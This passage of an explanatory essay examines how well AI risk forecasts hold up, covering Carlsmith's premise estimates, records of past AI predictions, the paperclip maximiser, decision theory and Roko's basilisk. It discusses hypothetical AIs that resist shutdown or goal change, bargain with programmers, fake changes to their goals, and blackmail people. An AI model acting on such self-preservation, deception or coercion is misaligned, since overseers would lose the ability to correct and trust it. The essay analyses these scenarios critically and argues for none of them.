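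Finally, she could give some probability, say 10%, to the catch-all hypothesis that the truth is something not on her list, and split the rest evenly between her two theories. To update, she needs to know how likely 50 heads in 100 tosses would be if neither theory were right. For a coin, she can assume that every other bias is equally likely, which makes every number of heads from 0 to 100 equally likely, at just under 1% each. After that result, she would still be 82% sure of the 40% theory. But after 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, she would favour the catch-all by more than six million to one.

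Reserving even a little probability for unlisted hypotheses can protect a forecaster from a bad list, if she can say what to expect when the list is wrong. She can do this for a coin, because its bias must lie between 0 and 100%. Nobody can do it for AI goals, because that would mean working out how likely the AI's behaviour is under goals nobody has thought of. The "other goals" row in Kokotajlo's forecast is a catch-all of this kind, and it is hard to see what observation would raise or lower its probability.

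### What nobody has thought of

In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's temperature and the way heat flows through rock that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old. His calculation left out the heat from radioactive decay inside the Earth because nobody knew about it then, not because he had considered it and judged it unlikely.

Kelvin could have looked at how often physicists' confident estimates had turned out to be badly wrong, and assigned that probability to having missed something in his own estimate of the Earth's age. But he still wouldn't have known whether the Earth was older or younger than he thought, or by how much.

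A forecaster of AI goals is in much the same position. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI's real goal is missing from her list, and a 5% chance that the AI will resist shutdown if its goal is on the list. The listed goals contribute 0.7 × 5%, or 3.5%, to her overall probability of resistance. The missing ones could contribute between 0% and 30%, so the total could be between 3.5% and 33.5%. She can defend that range, but to pick a number within it she would have to guess how an AI with a goal she hasn't thought of would behave.

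A strong enough version of the instrumental convergence thesis would let her raise her estimate towards the top of the range, because if nearly every possible goal gave an AI a reason to resist shutdown, the goals she hasn't thought of would too. But the formal results support this only for certain kinds of goals, and she can't check whether a goal she hasn't thought of is one of them.

### The chance that an argument is flawed

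Predictions also go wrong because of bad reasoning, and there is a simple formula for taking this into account. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine reading a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's authors have really estimated the probability of the catastrophe *if their argument is sound*. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, what the reader wants is

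P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose the argument looks solid, and the reader thinks there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is flawed. She also thinks that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is still only one in a thousand. Then:

- If the argument is sound: one in a billion × 0.999, or about one in a billion
- If the argument is flawed: one in a thousand × one in a thousand, or one in a million

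The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report contains a mistake.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of error is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. They also describe a safety report on an American particle collider, which put the risk of converting the Earth into "strange matter" at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis behind that figure had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the report estimated. The reasoning did have a gap. It relied partly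 on the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe that. The collider had been running for five years before anyone noticed and fixed the gap.

The formula limits confident predictions of catastrophe too. Suppose someone argues that superintelligence would be 99.9% likely to kill everyone. A reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and that if it is, the chance of everyone being killed is 20%. Her own probability should be 0.9 × 99.9% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 92%. If she thinks the argument is as likely to be flawed as sound, it should be about 60%. To stay above 99%, she would have to put the chance of a flaw at about 1% or less, which would be extraordinary confidence in an argument about a kind of mind that nobody has observed.

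The formula changes a middling estimate little when errors are rare, but when they are common, it mostly shows how much the argument leaves uncertain. If the argument gives a probability of 10% and has an even chance of being flawed, the answer could be anything from 5% to 55%, depending on how likely the outcome is if the argument is flawed.

Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in calculations, in models and in the theories behind them. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. Kelvin's error was in the theory. Calculation errors matter least for arguments about AI goals, since a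 computer could check every line of a theorem about agents with random desires without showing whether a real AI's desires are like that.

A conclusion is much more reliable when a second, independent argument supports it. If three arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that all three are flawed is only 0.1%. One study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider took a similar approach. It argued first that the black holes would evaporate. Even if they didn't, it argued, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and in that case cosmic rays would already have shown them to be harmless. If they could lose their charge, the survival of dense old stars still ruled out the dangerous kinds. Arguments about AI goals are rarely so independent. Several of the arguments that AI will seek power assume that it will choose whatever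 best serves some fixed goal, so they all fail if that assumption is wrong.

### Arguments with many steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) is the best-known attempt to quantify the danger from power-seeking AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

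| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build AI that makes plans, understands its situation and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science and political strategy | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| It will be much harder to build such AI without unintended power-seeking than to build a flawed version that people still want to use | 40% |
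| Some of these systems will seek power in ways that do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This will end with all of humanity permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Yudkowsky thinks that estimating an event's probability by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it tends to produce numbers that are much too low. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is Nate Silver, an election forecaster who listed six things Donald Trump had to do to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which makes about 1.6% overall. After Trump had done the first four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would do the last two, but prediction markets gave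 him 74%.

Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people don't really imagine the earlier stages having happened. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the fifth should be higher. People also forget that there may be other routes to the same result, and they are reluctant to give very high probabilities. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that the markets' figure meant something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention, which would have sounded overconfident to anybody who had read about overconfidence. Six stages at 90% each give an overall chance of 53%, but at 80% each they give only 26%, and a sceptic can always lower the result further by adding stages.

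Carlsmith did make his probabilities conditional, which answers part of the complaint, but conditional probabilities are still hard to estimate well. To judge the fifth premise, he had to imagine a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. The methods for controlling AI have turned out to be poor in that world, which makes a complete loss of control more likely. But people there are also badly frightened and may be shutting systems down, which makes it less likely. Someone who overlooks this reaction will overstate the danger when multiplying the probabilities.

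Leaving out a necessary step can also make a conclusion seem more likely than it is. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes an opposite error, which is to list many separate ways for something to happen and slightly overestimate the chance of each. Ten independent routes to disaster with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance of disaster overall. If the true figure for each is 1%, the overall chance is under 10%.

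Carlsmith's 5% covers only the cases in which all six premises are true, but AI might also take over when one of them is false. For example, even if people had no strong incentive to build such AI, someone might build it anyway, and it might take over. In the formula above, this means P(X|not A) isn't zero. Carlsmith says there are many other ways to be worried about AI, so he didn't mean 5% as an estimate of the danger from AI as a whole.

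Yudkowsky advises people not to reason in stages. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) recommends nearly the opposite, because experts tend to do better on problems they can break into parts. That advice seems better, as long as nobody takes the final number too seriously. The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, so the errors all come from what people put into it. Raising each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities by ten percentage points would have made the total 12%, and lowering them by ten would have made it 2%. The list of premises is more useful than the total because it shows where two people disagree. One reader may first disagree at the third premise and another at the fifth, and they would need quite different evidence to change their minds.

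### How famous AI predictions turned out

Armstrong and colleagues looked at 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when AI would match humans. The predicted dates were scattered over many decades and showed no sign of converging, and experts' predictions varied about as much as everyone else's. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were made, and the predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest.

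Such results are not surprising, because people learn to judge well when they repeat the same task and quickly find out whether they were right. Someone predicting when human-level AI will arrive gets no such feedback, and someone predicting its goals is even worse off.

Armstrong and colleagues also studied five famous cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research got its name. Its organisers thought that ten people could make a significant advance over one summer on getting machines to use language, form concepts or improve themselves. They were among the best-qualified people in the world, and they had planned carefully. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, compared AI research to alchemy. He correctly predicted that computers would have trouble with ambiguous language and that the optimism of the time would fade. Anyone judging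 by credentials would have wrongly trusted the organisers over Dreyfus. But Dreyfus also went too far, suggesting that computers might be near the limit of what they could do.

Even judgments about past predictions can become outdated. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had yet completed the tasks on the Dartmouth list. Machines now use language fluently and solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for over a century, so the organisers seem to have been right about what machines could eventually do, though wrong about how much could be done in one summer.

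Nine volunteers judged 172 predictions about 2009 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had published ten years earlier. They rated 42% of them true or weakly true, which is fairly impressive given how specific many were. Kurzweil's own review found 102 out of 108 correct. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that his model, which extended exponential trends in computing, deserves more trust than his judgement. The annual State of AI Report was less generous in grading its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

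The fifth famous case that Armstrong and colleagues examined was Omohundro's prediction about AI goals. He had argued that AIs of almost any design, even one built only to play chess, would develop certain "drives", much like the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list. Armstrong and colleagues split this into a weak claim, that an AI could develop these drives, and a strong claim, that it very probably would. They consider the weak claim almost certainly true, because each drive would help the AI achieve its goal.

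The strong claim needs assumptions that Omohundro didn't state. Many people turn down powerful careers and make no effort to become more rational. If an AI could have any motive a human can, the strong claim requires either that superintelligent AIs would differ from these people, or that these people would change if they became superintelligent. An AI might also have a reason not to turn itself into an expected utility maximiser. A maximiser would sacrifice anything left out of its utility function for the smallest gain in what was included, so an AI that didn't fully understand its own values could permanently lose some of them.

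Armstrong and colleagues suggest using Omohundro's agent as economists use supply and demand curves, as a simplified case from which designers can explain how their own system differs. This seems the best use for it. They also say that critics keep proposing easy answers that turn out to be wrong, and count this as evidence for the weak and strong claims. This evidence is rather weak, because some of the answers came from question sessions at conferences, and a prediction can be false even if many hasty objections to it fail.

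### More recent forecasts

Since then, forecasters have started to answer precise questions with deadlines, so their forecasts can be scored. In 2022, a tournament asked 169 people for forecasts about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions with known answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, an AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

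The forecasters expected far more progress than there was in clean hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply too cautious about technology. Across all the questions, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still no better than extending the trend.

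People who follow AI closely have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, most of them with some professional or academic experience in AI. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were much less accurate about the world outside the tests. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated, by a factor of about three, how many Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem.

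Forecasters have also sometimes expected progress too soon. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress on the measurable quantities in *AI 2027* was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. So a forecaster can't correct for past mistakes just by expecting everything sooner.

Sudden discoveries are especially hard to predict. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish goals that people can reach by steady work from goals that need a new idea. Their example of the second kind is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and they asked how anyone would predict when it will be proved. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or help substantially, by 2040.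 AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reports a figure of 20% for 2030.

It took about a year. Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that OpenAI released a solution to another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. One surprise doesn't show that 20% was a bad estimate, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. But together with the Olympiad result, it suggests that many careful people have been too slow to expect progress in mathematics.

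Nearly all of this evidence is about what AI can do, how soon, and its effects on things like revenue. Forecasts about what goals AI will have hardly have any track record. The contest to predict the side effects of training is a rare exception, and even the best entries did poorly. A good record on easier questions is no substitute, because in the 2022 tournament, the participants who were most accurate about the near future were no more or less worried about human extinction than the rest.

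## What thought experiments about superintelligence assume

Because forecasts about AI goals have hardly any track record, people often argue about them using imagined cases. An imagined case can show that something is possible or suggest that it is likely. A story about a burglar who climbs in through a skylight is enough to show that a locked front door doesn't make a house safe, but someone would have to look at real burglaries to find out whether burglars usually come in that way.

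### The paperclip maximiser

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) argued that an AI need not have human motives. He thought it "perfectly possible" for a superintelligence to have an arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and to resist any attempt to change it. He also imagined a well-meaning team that gives an AI this goal by mistake. The AI turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

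*Paperclip Maximizer* (2022) explains that the thought experiment uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build an AI with the goal of making them, and because they stir up less emotion than curing cancer or winning wars. It would therefore be strange to read the example as a forecast.

The story assumes that the AI has one final goal, that it never has enough paperclips, that it pursues them reliably and that its goal stays the same. How much of this is necessary depends on what the story is for:

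| Assumption | To show that an intelligent agent could have a pointless goal | To show that a harmless-sounding goal could be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| One final goal | Not needed, since a pointless goal could be one of several | No other goal can be strong enough to protect people |
| Never has enough | Not needed | Needed, unless something else keeps the AI gathering resources |
| Reliable pursuit | The AI must plan well enough to count as intelligent | It must also be able to overcome resistance |
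| Unchanging goal | Not needed | The goal must last until the damage is done |

Predicting that a real AI would behave like this requires evidence that all four assumptions are likely to be true of it, and the story provides none.

The danger doesn't entirely depend on the goal being endless. Bostrom later considered an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could still use more resources to check that it counted correctly, then check again. Each check adds less expected utility than the one before, but an expected utility maximiser with no better use for the resources would keep checking.

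A small penalty for each check would stop the AI from checking its paperclips endlessly. Suppose it values success at 1, each check lowers that value by 0.001, and it is 99% sure that it has 32 good paperclips. If one check would make it 99.9% sure, that check is worth 0.009, so it checks. A second check would make it 99.99% sure, but that gain is worth only 0.0009, less than the penalty, so it stops. An agent that settles for a good enough result, like Simon's house-seller, might not check at all.

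In the 2003 paper, Bostrom reassures readers that a superintelligence that started out friendly would stay friendly, because agents tend to keep their goals. But he limits this argument to agents with an explicit set of goals and a clearly identified top goal. He thinks humans may not have a top goal. An AI whose motives come from training might not have one either.

### Agents that change their goals to make a deal

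Even an agent with one explicit goal could have a reason to change it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical paperclip maximiser whose programmers are about to switch it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but they would expect it to break the promise once they no longer posed a threat to it. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, and makes its code easier to read so that they can verify the change.

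Suppose this AI, if left on, would make 1,000 tonnes of paperclips with its original goal and 500 tonnes with the new one. The programmers will leave it on with a probability of 10% if it keeps the original goal and 90% if it changes. Its expected output is then 100 tonnes if it keeps its goal and 450 if it doesn't, so changing is the better choice by the standard of the original goal.

According to Miller and colleagues, an agent will usually change its own goal only if it expects the change to serve its old goal, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goal. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to change its goal, but one with a few strong rivals probably would, to some extent. If many evenly matched AIs were competing to survive and couldn't agree to limit the competition, they might all end up with nearly the same utility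 function, devoted mostly to influencing one another.

A series of such deals can end badly for the original goal. In another example, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts the goal of making both products. They then meet a powerful AI that aims to make thumbtacks and eliminate paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because, under their shared goal, enough extra thumbtacks would make up for the loss of every paperclip. The original paperclip maximiser now aims to eliminate paperclips. It could have prevented this by ruling out in advance any later change that was bad for paperclips, but its ally would then have trusted it less.

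Miller and colleagues present these cases as counterexamples only to a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, in which almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence in *every* environment. The cases don't refute Bostrom's claim about what is possible. They are a bigger problem for forecasts that start from an agent's first goal, because the forecaster also has to know whom the agent will need to deal with. The cases are imagined, though, and they assume that others can observe an agent's goals, which is difficult. An AI would gain more by pretending to change its goals than by changing them, so the programmers would want proof that is hard to fake, and current tools can't reliably provide it.

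### Newcomb's problem

An agent's promise or threat is hard to believe if the agent will have no reason to carry it out when the time comes. Whether the agent would do so anyway depends on how it makes decisions, which philosophers study using Newcomb's problem.

A player faces two boxes. One is open and holds $1,000. The other is closed and holds either $1 million or nothing. She can take both boxes or only the closed one. A very accurate predictor has already put the $1 million in the closed box if it expected her to take only that box, and has left it empty if it expected her to take both. There are three main answers:

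- **Causal decision theory** recommends the act that will cause the best result. Nothing she does now can change what is in the closed box, so she should take both and get an extra $1,000.
- **Evidential decision theory** recommends the act that would be the best news. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. She should take only the closed box.
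- **Policy-based theories** recommend following whichever rule gives the best results overall. People whose rule is to take only the closed box usually find it full, so she should do the same.

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory is close to the policy-based answer. Under this theory, agents should decide as if they were determining the output of the abstract computation they carry out, as IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* explains. If the predictor ran the same computation, the player's decision also determines the prediction. The cryptographer Wei Dai later developed updateless decision theory. In its standard form, the agent chooses a whole policy instead of a single act.

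The evidential and policy-based answers differ if the player can see into both boxes. Suppose she sees the $1 million. Her choice no longer gives her evidence about what the box holds, so under evidential decision theory she should take both. A policy-based player still leaves the $1,000 behind, because people who follow that rule are more likely to find the box full.

Leaving the $1,000 can pay only if the prediction depends on what the player would do. In the original problem, the average gain from being someone who takes one box is

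[P(full | she would take one) − P(full | she would take both)] × $1,000,000 − $1,000

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the difference in brackets is 98 percentage points and the gain from taking only one box is $979,000. If the predictor tosses a coin instead, the difference is zero and she loses $1,000 by taking only one box. All three theories then agree that she should take both.

### Trade and threats between agents that never meet

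Similar reasoning can apply to two agents that never communicate. *Roko's Basilisk*, a page on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, describes a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. They get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, she gets nothing and the other gets $15.

Suppose a player faces an exact copy of herself. Under causal decision theory, she should not cooperate, because not cooperating pays more whatever the copy does. But the copy will make the same choice as she does, so she will get $10 if she cooperates and $1 if she doesn't. Under the other decision theories, she should therefore cooperate, even if the copy is on another planet or in another century. People call this kind of cooperation acausal trade, because neither player's choice causes the other's.

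To cooperate, agents that aren't copies of each other have to know a lot about each other. For example, two players will cooperate if both use timeless decision theory and both know this. Agents must also have something to gain from cooperating. One reader of *Acausal Normalcy*, a forum post about this kind of cooperation, suggests that the more powerful an agent is, the less interested it will be in cooperating, though it may be unsure how its power compares with that of others.

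Threats seem to work in the same way. In an example from LessWrong, Alice is alive now and Bob is a program that will run later. Bob will do things Alice likes if she has left it a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. Alice knows this because she has Bob's exact code. If she is certain that Bob will exist, she seems to have a reason to pay. If Bob used causal decision theory, she could ignore the threat, because the code would show her that Bob wouldn't waste resources responding to a choice she had already made.

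### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko applied this idea to superintelligence. He considered Yudkowsky's proposal for a safe AI, which would pursue the goals humanity would have after much more thought. Such an AI could do more good the sooner it was built. Roko suggested that it might therefore have committed itself to punishing anyone who knew about threats to human survival but didn't give all their spare income to reducing them, because people who expected this punishment would give more.

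Roko thought that the AI would particularly target people who had considered his argument, so the idea became known as a basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. He concluded that nobody should build an AI that reasons this way, and he wasn't trying to raise money for one.

Most LessWrong users who responded rejected the argument. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. The ban drew attention to the argument and led outsiders to assume that he and his readers believed it. He later wrote that he had never thought Roko was right, but had worried that some variant of the idea might work and saw no benefit to anyone in spreading it.

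Roko's basilisk is a very weak argument, and it gives nobody a good reason to be afraid or to change what they do. For the threat to work, all of the following would have to be true:

- The agent will exist.
- Its goals favour an earlier start.
- It can model people from its past accurately.
- Punishing them afterwards serves its goals.
- People today can predict it well enough for the threat to influence them.
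- No other possible agent cancels out the incentive.

### What the agent would have to be like

Someone may well build a superintelligence, but Roko's argument requires one that punishes people for what they did before it existed. People who don't want such an agent can try not to build it, as Roko recommended.

Many goals would favour an earlier start. An AI that cures diseases could save more people if it started sooner, and a paperclip maximiser would have more time to make paperclips. An AI that only had to finish a particular task might have no reason to prefer an earlier start. In Roko's version, the AI's concern for human values is also a reason for it not to punish anyone. Yudkowsky thought it obvious that no AI built on his proposal would carry out the punishment, since people generally object to torture and blackmail.

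*Roko's Basilisk May Work on Humans*, a LessWrong post that gives an unusually full defence of the argument, concedes that Roko's original AI is unlikely to exist. The post replaces that AI with one that isn't benevolent and wants to exist in as many possible worlds as it can. This avoids the conflict with human values, but it assumes a more specific goal, which needs its own evidence.

A superintelligence might know a lot about people who left long written records, perhaps even who had heard of the argument and who had helped to build AI. It would have more trouble working out why somebody hadn't helped. They might have been unconvinced, short of money or busy with something else, and the threat could have changed their behaviour only in some of these cases. An agent with enough data might still work out the reason, so this is not the argument's most serious problem.

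By the time the agent exists, everyone has already either helped to build it or not. Punishing those who didn't would use up resources and couldn't change the past, so an agent that followed causal decision theory wouldn't punish anyone. An agent that followed evidential decision theory generally wouldn't either, because it would already know that it existed and who had helped, like a player in Newcomb's problem who can see the $1 million in the box. Only something like a policy-based theory could give the agent a reason to punish anyone, and only if having a policy of punishment had made people more likely to help.

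Even if the agent wanted a reputation for carrying out its threats, it wouldn't have to punish people for ignoring a threat that somebody else had imagined. A reputation would help it in future dealings, and it could earn one by keeping its word to people it actually dealt with.

### What a person can know about the agent

In Roko's basilisk, the person living today has the role of Newcomb's predictor, and the future agent has the role of the player. She decides whether to help according to what she expects the agent to do. The agent later decides whether to pay the cost of punishing people who didn't help. For each person who doesn't help, punishment costs the agent something, so the policy benefits it only if this is positive:

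[P(she helps | it would punish) − P(she helps | it would not)] × value of her help − expected cost of punishing

If someone reads about Roko's basilisk, a future agent that would punish people who didn't help create it, she may become worried and help. But she would have read the same article even if the future agent were going to punish nobody, so her decision to help doesn't depend on what the agent would really do. The agent therefore gains nothing by being one that punishes people, just as a player in Newcomb's problem gains nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind if the predictor only tosses a coin. This holds even under the decision theories that recommend taking one box in the standard problem.

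An ordinary case works the same way. A boy tells his sister that the new neighbour, whom neither of them has met, shouts at children with untidy rooms, and she tidies hers. The neighbour has no reason to start shouting, because the girl's belief came from her brother and she would have tidied her room even if the neighbour were kind.

Alice's position is different because she has Bob's code. If Bob had been a different program, she would have read different code and might not have paid. Nobody has the code of a future superintelligence. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to set themselves up for this sort of blackmail even if they tried. He added that the agent would most like to be believed without having to carry out the threat. A person would need very detailed knowledge of the agent to rule out a bluff, and she would have no reason to seek it.

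*Roko's Basilisk May Work on Humans* gives the best reply. It argues that a person needs to understand only how a superintelligent agent decides whether to punish her, because most of the agent's mind has nothing to do with that decision. The reasoning behind the decision may be simple. If she and the agent both follow the same short argument to its conclusion, her prediction does depend on the agent's reasoning, much as two people who add the same column of figures get the same total.

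Addition has one right answer, and both people know the rules. The post grants that an agent could match people's expectations whether it decides to punish or not, so a person who follows the argument perfectly still can't tell which kind of agent she is dealing with. The post also accepts that the agent could run through the argument in a sealed-off part of its mind and then ignore the result. It answers that the argument would then have been unsound, and the person mistaken to believe it. But she can't tell whether the argument is sound without knowing more about the agent.

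A defender could also point out that a superintelligence might lose almost nothing by punishing people and gain an enormous amount from an earlier start, so even a tiny increase in how likely people are to help could make punishment worthwhile. But the threat could also make people less likely to help. Roko himself reacted to it by opposing building the AI, and if people who correctly foresaw the punishment tended to react as he did, being the kind of agent that punishes people would make the agent less likely to exist. Roko suggests in the post that the agent could lose less by punishing people in only a few randomly selected worlds, but this wouldn't make anyone's picture of the agent more accurate.

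### Agents with opposite demands

A worried person who decides to obey anyway has to choose which possible agent to obey. If one would punish her for not helping to build it, a rival might punish her for helping the first. Another might punish anyone who gives in to threats, to discourage other agents from making them. One reader of LessWrong's page asks about an AI that rewards the people who helped it and does nothing to the rest.

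The usual answer, correctly, is that these possibilities needn't cancel out exactly, since not knowing how likely two agents are doesn't make them equally likely. But to have a reason to obey, she needs evidence that obeying would make punishment less likely overall. The version that demands help is the most famous, but its fame reflects what people like to write about and is very little evidence of which AI they will build.

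*Roko's Basilisk May Work on Humans* offers another answer. If superintelligences can threaten people across time, they should also be able to coordinate across time, and they could agree on a single demand. That might work for agents that wanted the same thing, but here each agent wants people to build it instead of its rivals, so their interests directly conflict. If they did agree, they might agree not to threaten people at all.

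The post also discusses whether superintelligences that care about people might retaliate against one that punished people. If the punisher expected to lose even a millionth of the universe it could otherwise use, the threat would be worth making only if it increased the share of possible worlds in which the punisher existed by at least as much. The post calls such an increase plausible but gives no way to estimate it.

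The post ultimately argues that the punishment is so severe that even a tiny chance of it should outweigh everything else. This resembles Pascal's mugging, in which someone demands money by threatening an enormous but very improbable harm. However severe the punishment is, it gives a person no reason to obey if obeying is as likely to cause it as to prevent it.

### Refusing threats as a policy

Yudkowsky recommended accepting offers that benefit both sides and ignoring blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer gains 10 when a victim pays and spends 1 on carrying out the threat when she doesn't. If it always carries out its threats, and she pays with probability p, it can expect

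10p − 1 × (1 − p)

This is positive only if p is more than 1/11 (about 9%). A blackmailer who knows she never pays has no reason to threaten her.

A blackmailer may not know who will refuse to pay. If it threatens 100 people and 20 of them pay 10 each, it gains 200, spends 80 on punishing the others, and still comes out ahead. The people who refused suffer even though their policy was good, so refusing doesn't protect people from every blackmailer. But an ordinary blackmailer can tell its victims what it wants and show them that it is serious, and Roko's agent can do neither before it exists. If 20 people help because of an article they read, the agent already has their help by the time it exists, and it gains nothing by punishing the other 80.

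It can also be difficult to say what counts as blackmail. Miller and colleagues compare someone who refuses to accept less than $80 of a shared $100 with someone who reasonably asks for $50, and with a barista who won't hand over a latte for less than $3.95. For cases like these, Yudkowsky suggests giving in just rarely enough that an unfair demand doesn't pay. If two people have to split $10 and one demands $6, the other should agree slightly less than five times in six, so that the demand brings in slightly less on average than the $5 from a fair split. Roko's basilisk is clearly blackmail, because the agent offers nothing in return except not punishing people.

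*Roko's Basilisk May Work on Humans* also suggests that the policy may come too late for someone who has already thought hard about the argument. But thinking about a threat doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. A blackmailer could care instead about whether the person would comply, and that person can decide not to at any time.

### Commitment between agents that can read each other

The setup with Alice and Bob is more realistic if both are AIs. Two programs could exchange their code, or let a third program inspect it and report only their goals. Each could then base its decision on what the other would do, which people can't do with Roko's agent. A commenter under *Roko's Basilisk May Work on Humans* finds the basilisk dreary and much less urgent than other problems with superintelligence, but thinks studying it could help settle whether dealings between agents that never interact are possible.

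Forecasting how such agents would behave requires knowing their decision theory as well as their goals and abilities. Two equally intelligent AIs that both wanted as much money as possible would act differently in Newcomb's problem if one used causal decision theory and the other used a policy-based theory. They might also treat promises differently. Nobody has yet worked out updateless decision theory in full, or proved which theories would give in to blackmail, so a forecaster can't assume that a superintelligence will settle on any theory people know today.

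Commitment doesn't always help the agent that makes it. If an AI has to split $100 with someone and has visibly made itself unable to accept less than $80, it will probably get $80. But if both sides have done this, they can't agree and both get nothing.

Being unable to lie can also put an AI at a disadvantage. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if it can't tell which it is. An AI that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever that is true, so if it says nothing, the attacker will know that the castle is weak. If a raid is a loss of 1 and the castle's destruction a loss of 10, an AI that the attacker knows can lie always loses 1, while one that the attacker knows can't lie loses 5 on average.

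## Small probabilities and very large stakes

Some people argue that everyone should act on a claim about superintelligence even if it is very unlikely to be true, because the stakes are so high. The best defence of Roko's basilisk ended with this argument, but the argument is much older than AI. In the 17th century, the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should wager on God's existence, because any chance of an infinite reward in heaven is worth more than whatever a believer gives up on Earth.

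The usual reply to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, including one who lets only atheists into heaven. A small chance of an infinite reward has the same infinite expected value as a large chance, so expected value gives no way to choose which god to bet on. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) raises much the same problem with finite stakes, so infinity is not the only cause.

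In Bostrom's version, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a reward tomorrow. The mugger claims to have magical powers from the Seventh Dimension. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the mugger will keep his word, at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days.

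- Keeping the wallet: 1
- Handing it over: 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100

Pascal hands over his wallet. If he had put the probability of being repaid at one in 10³⁰, the mugger could have offered 10³² days of life. Pascal's utility function is unbounded, meaning that there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, so some offer is large enough to persuade him at any probability above zero.

Yudkowsky's mugger threatens to kill 3^^^^3 people unless he gets five dollars. In this notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high. Each extra arrow makes the number vastly larger but adds almost nothing to the length of its description. A common rule for setting priors gives lower probabilities to hypotheses that take longer to describe, so it barely lowers the probability of the threat as the number of deaths grows.
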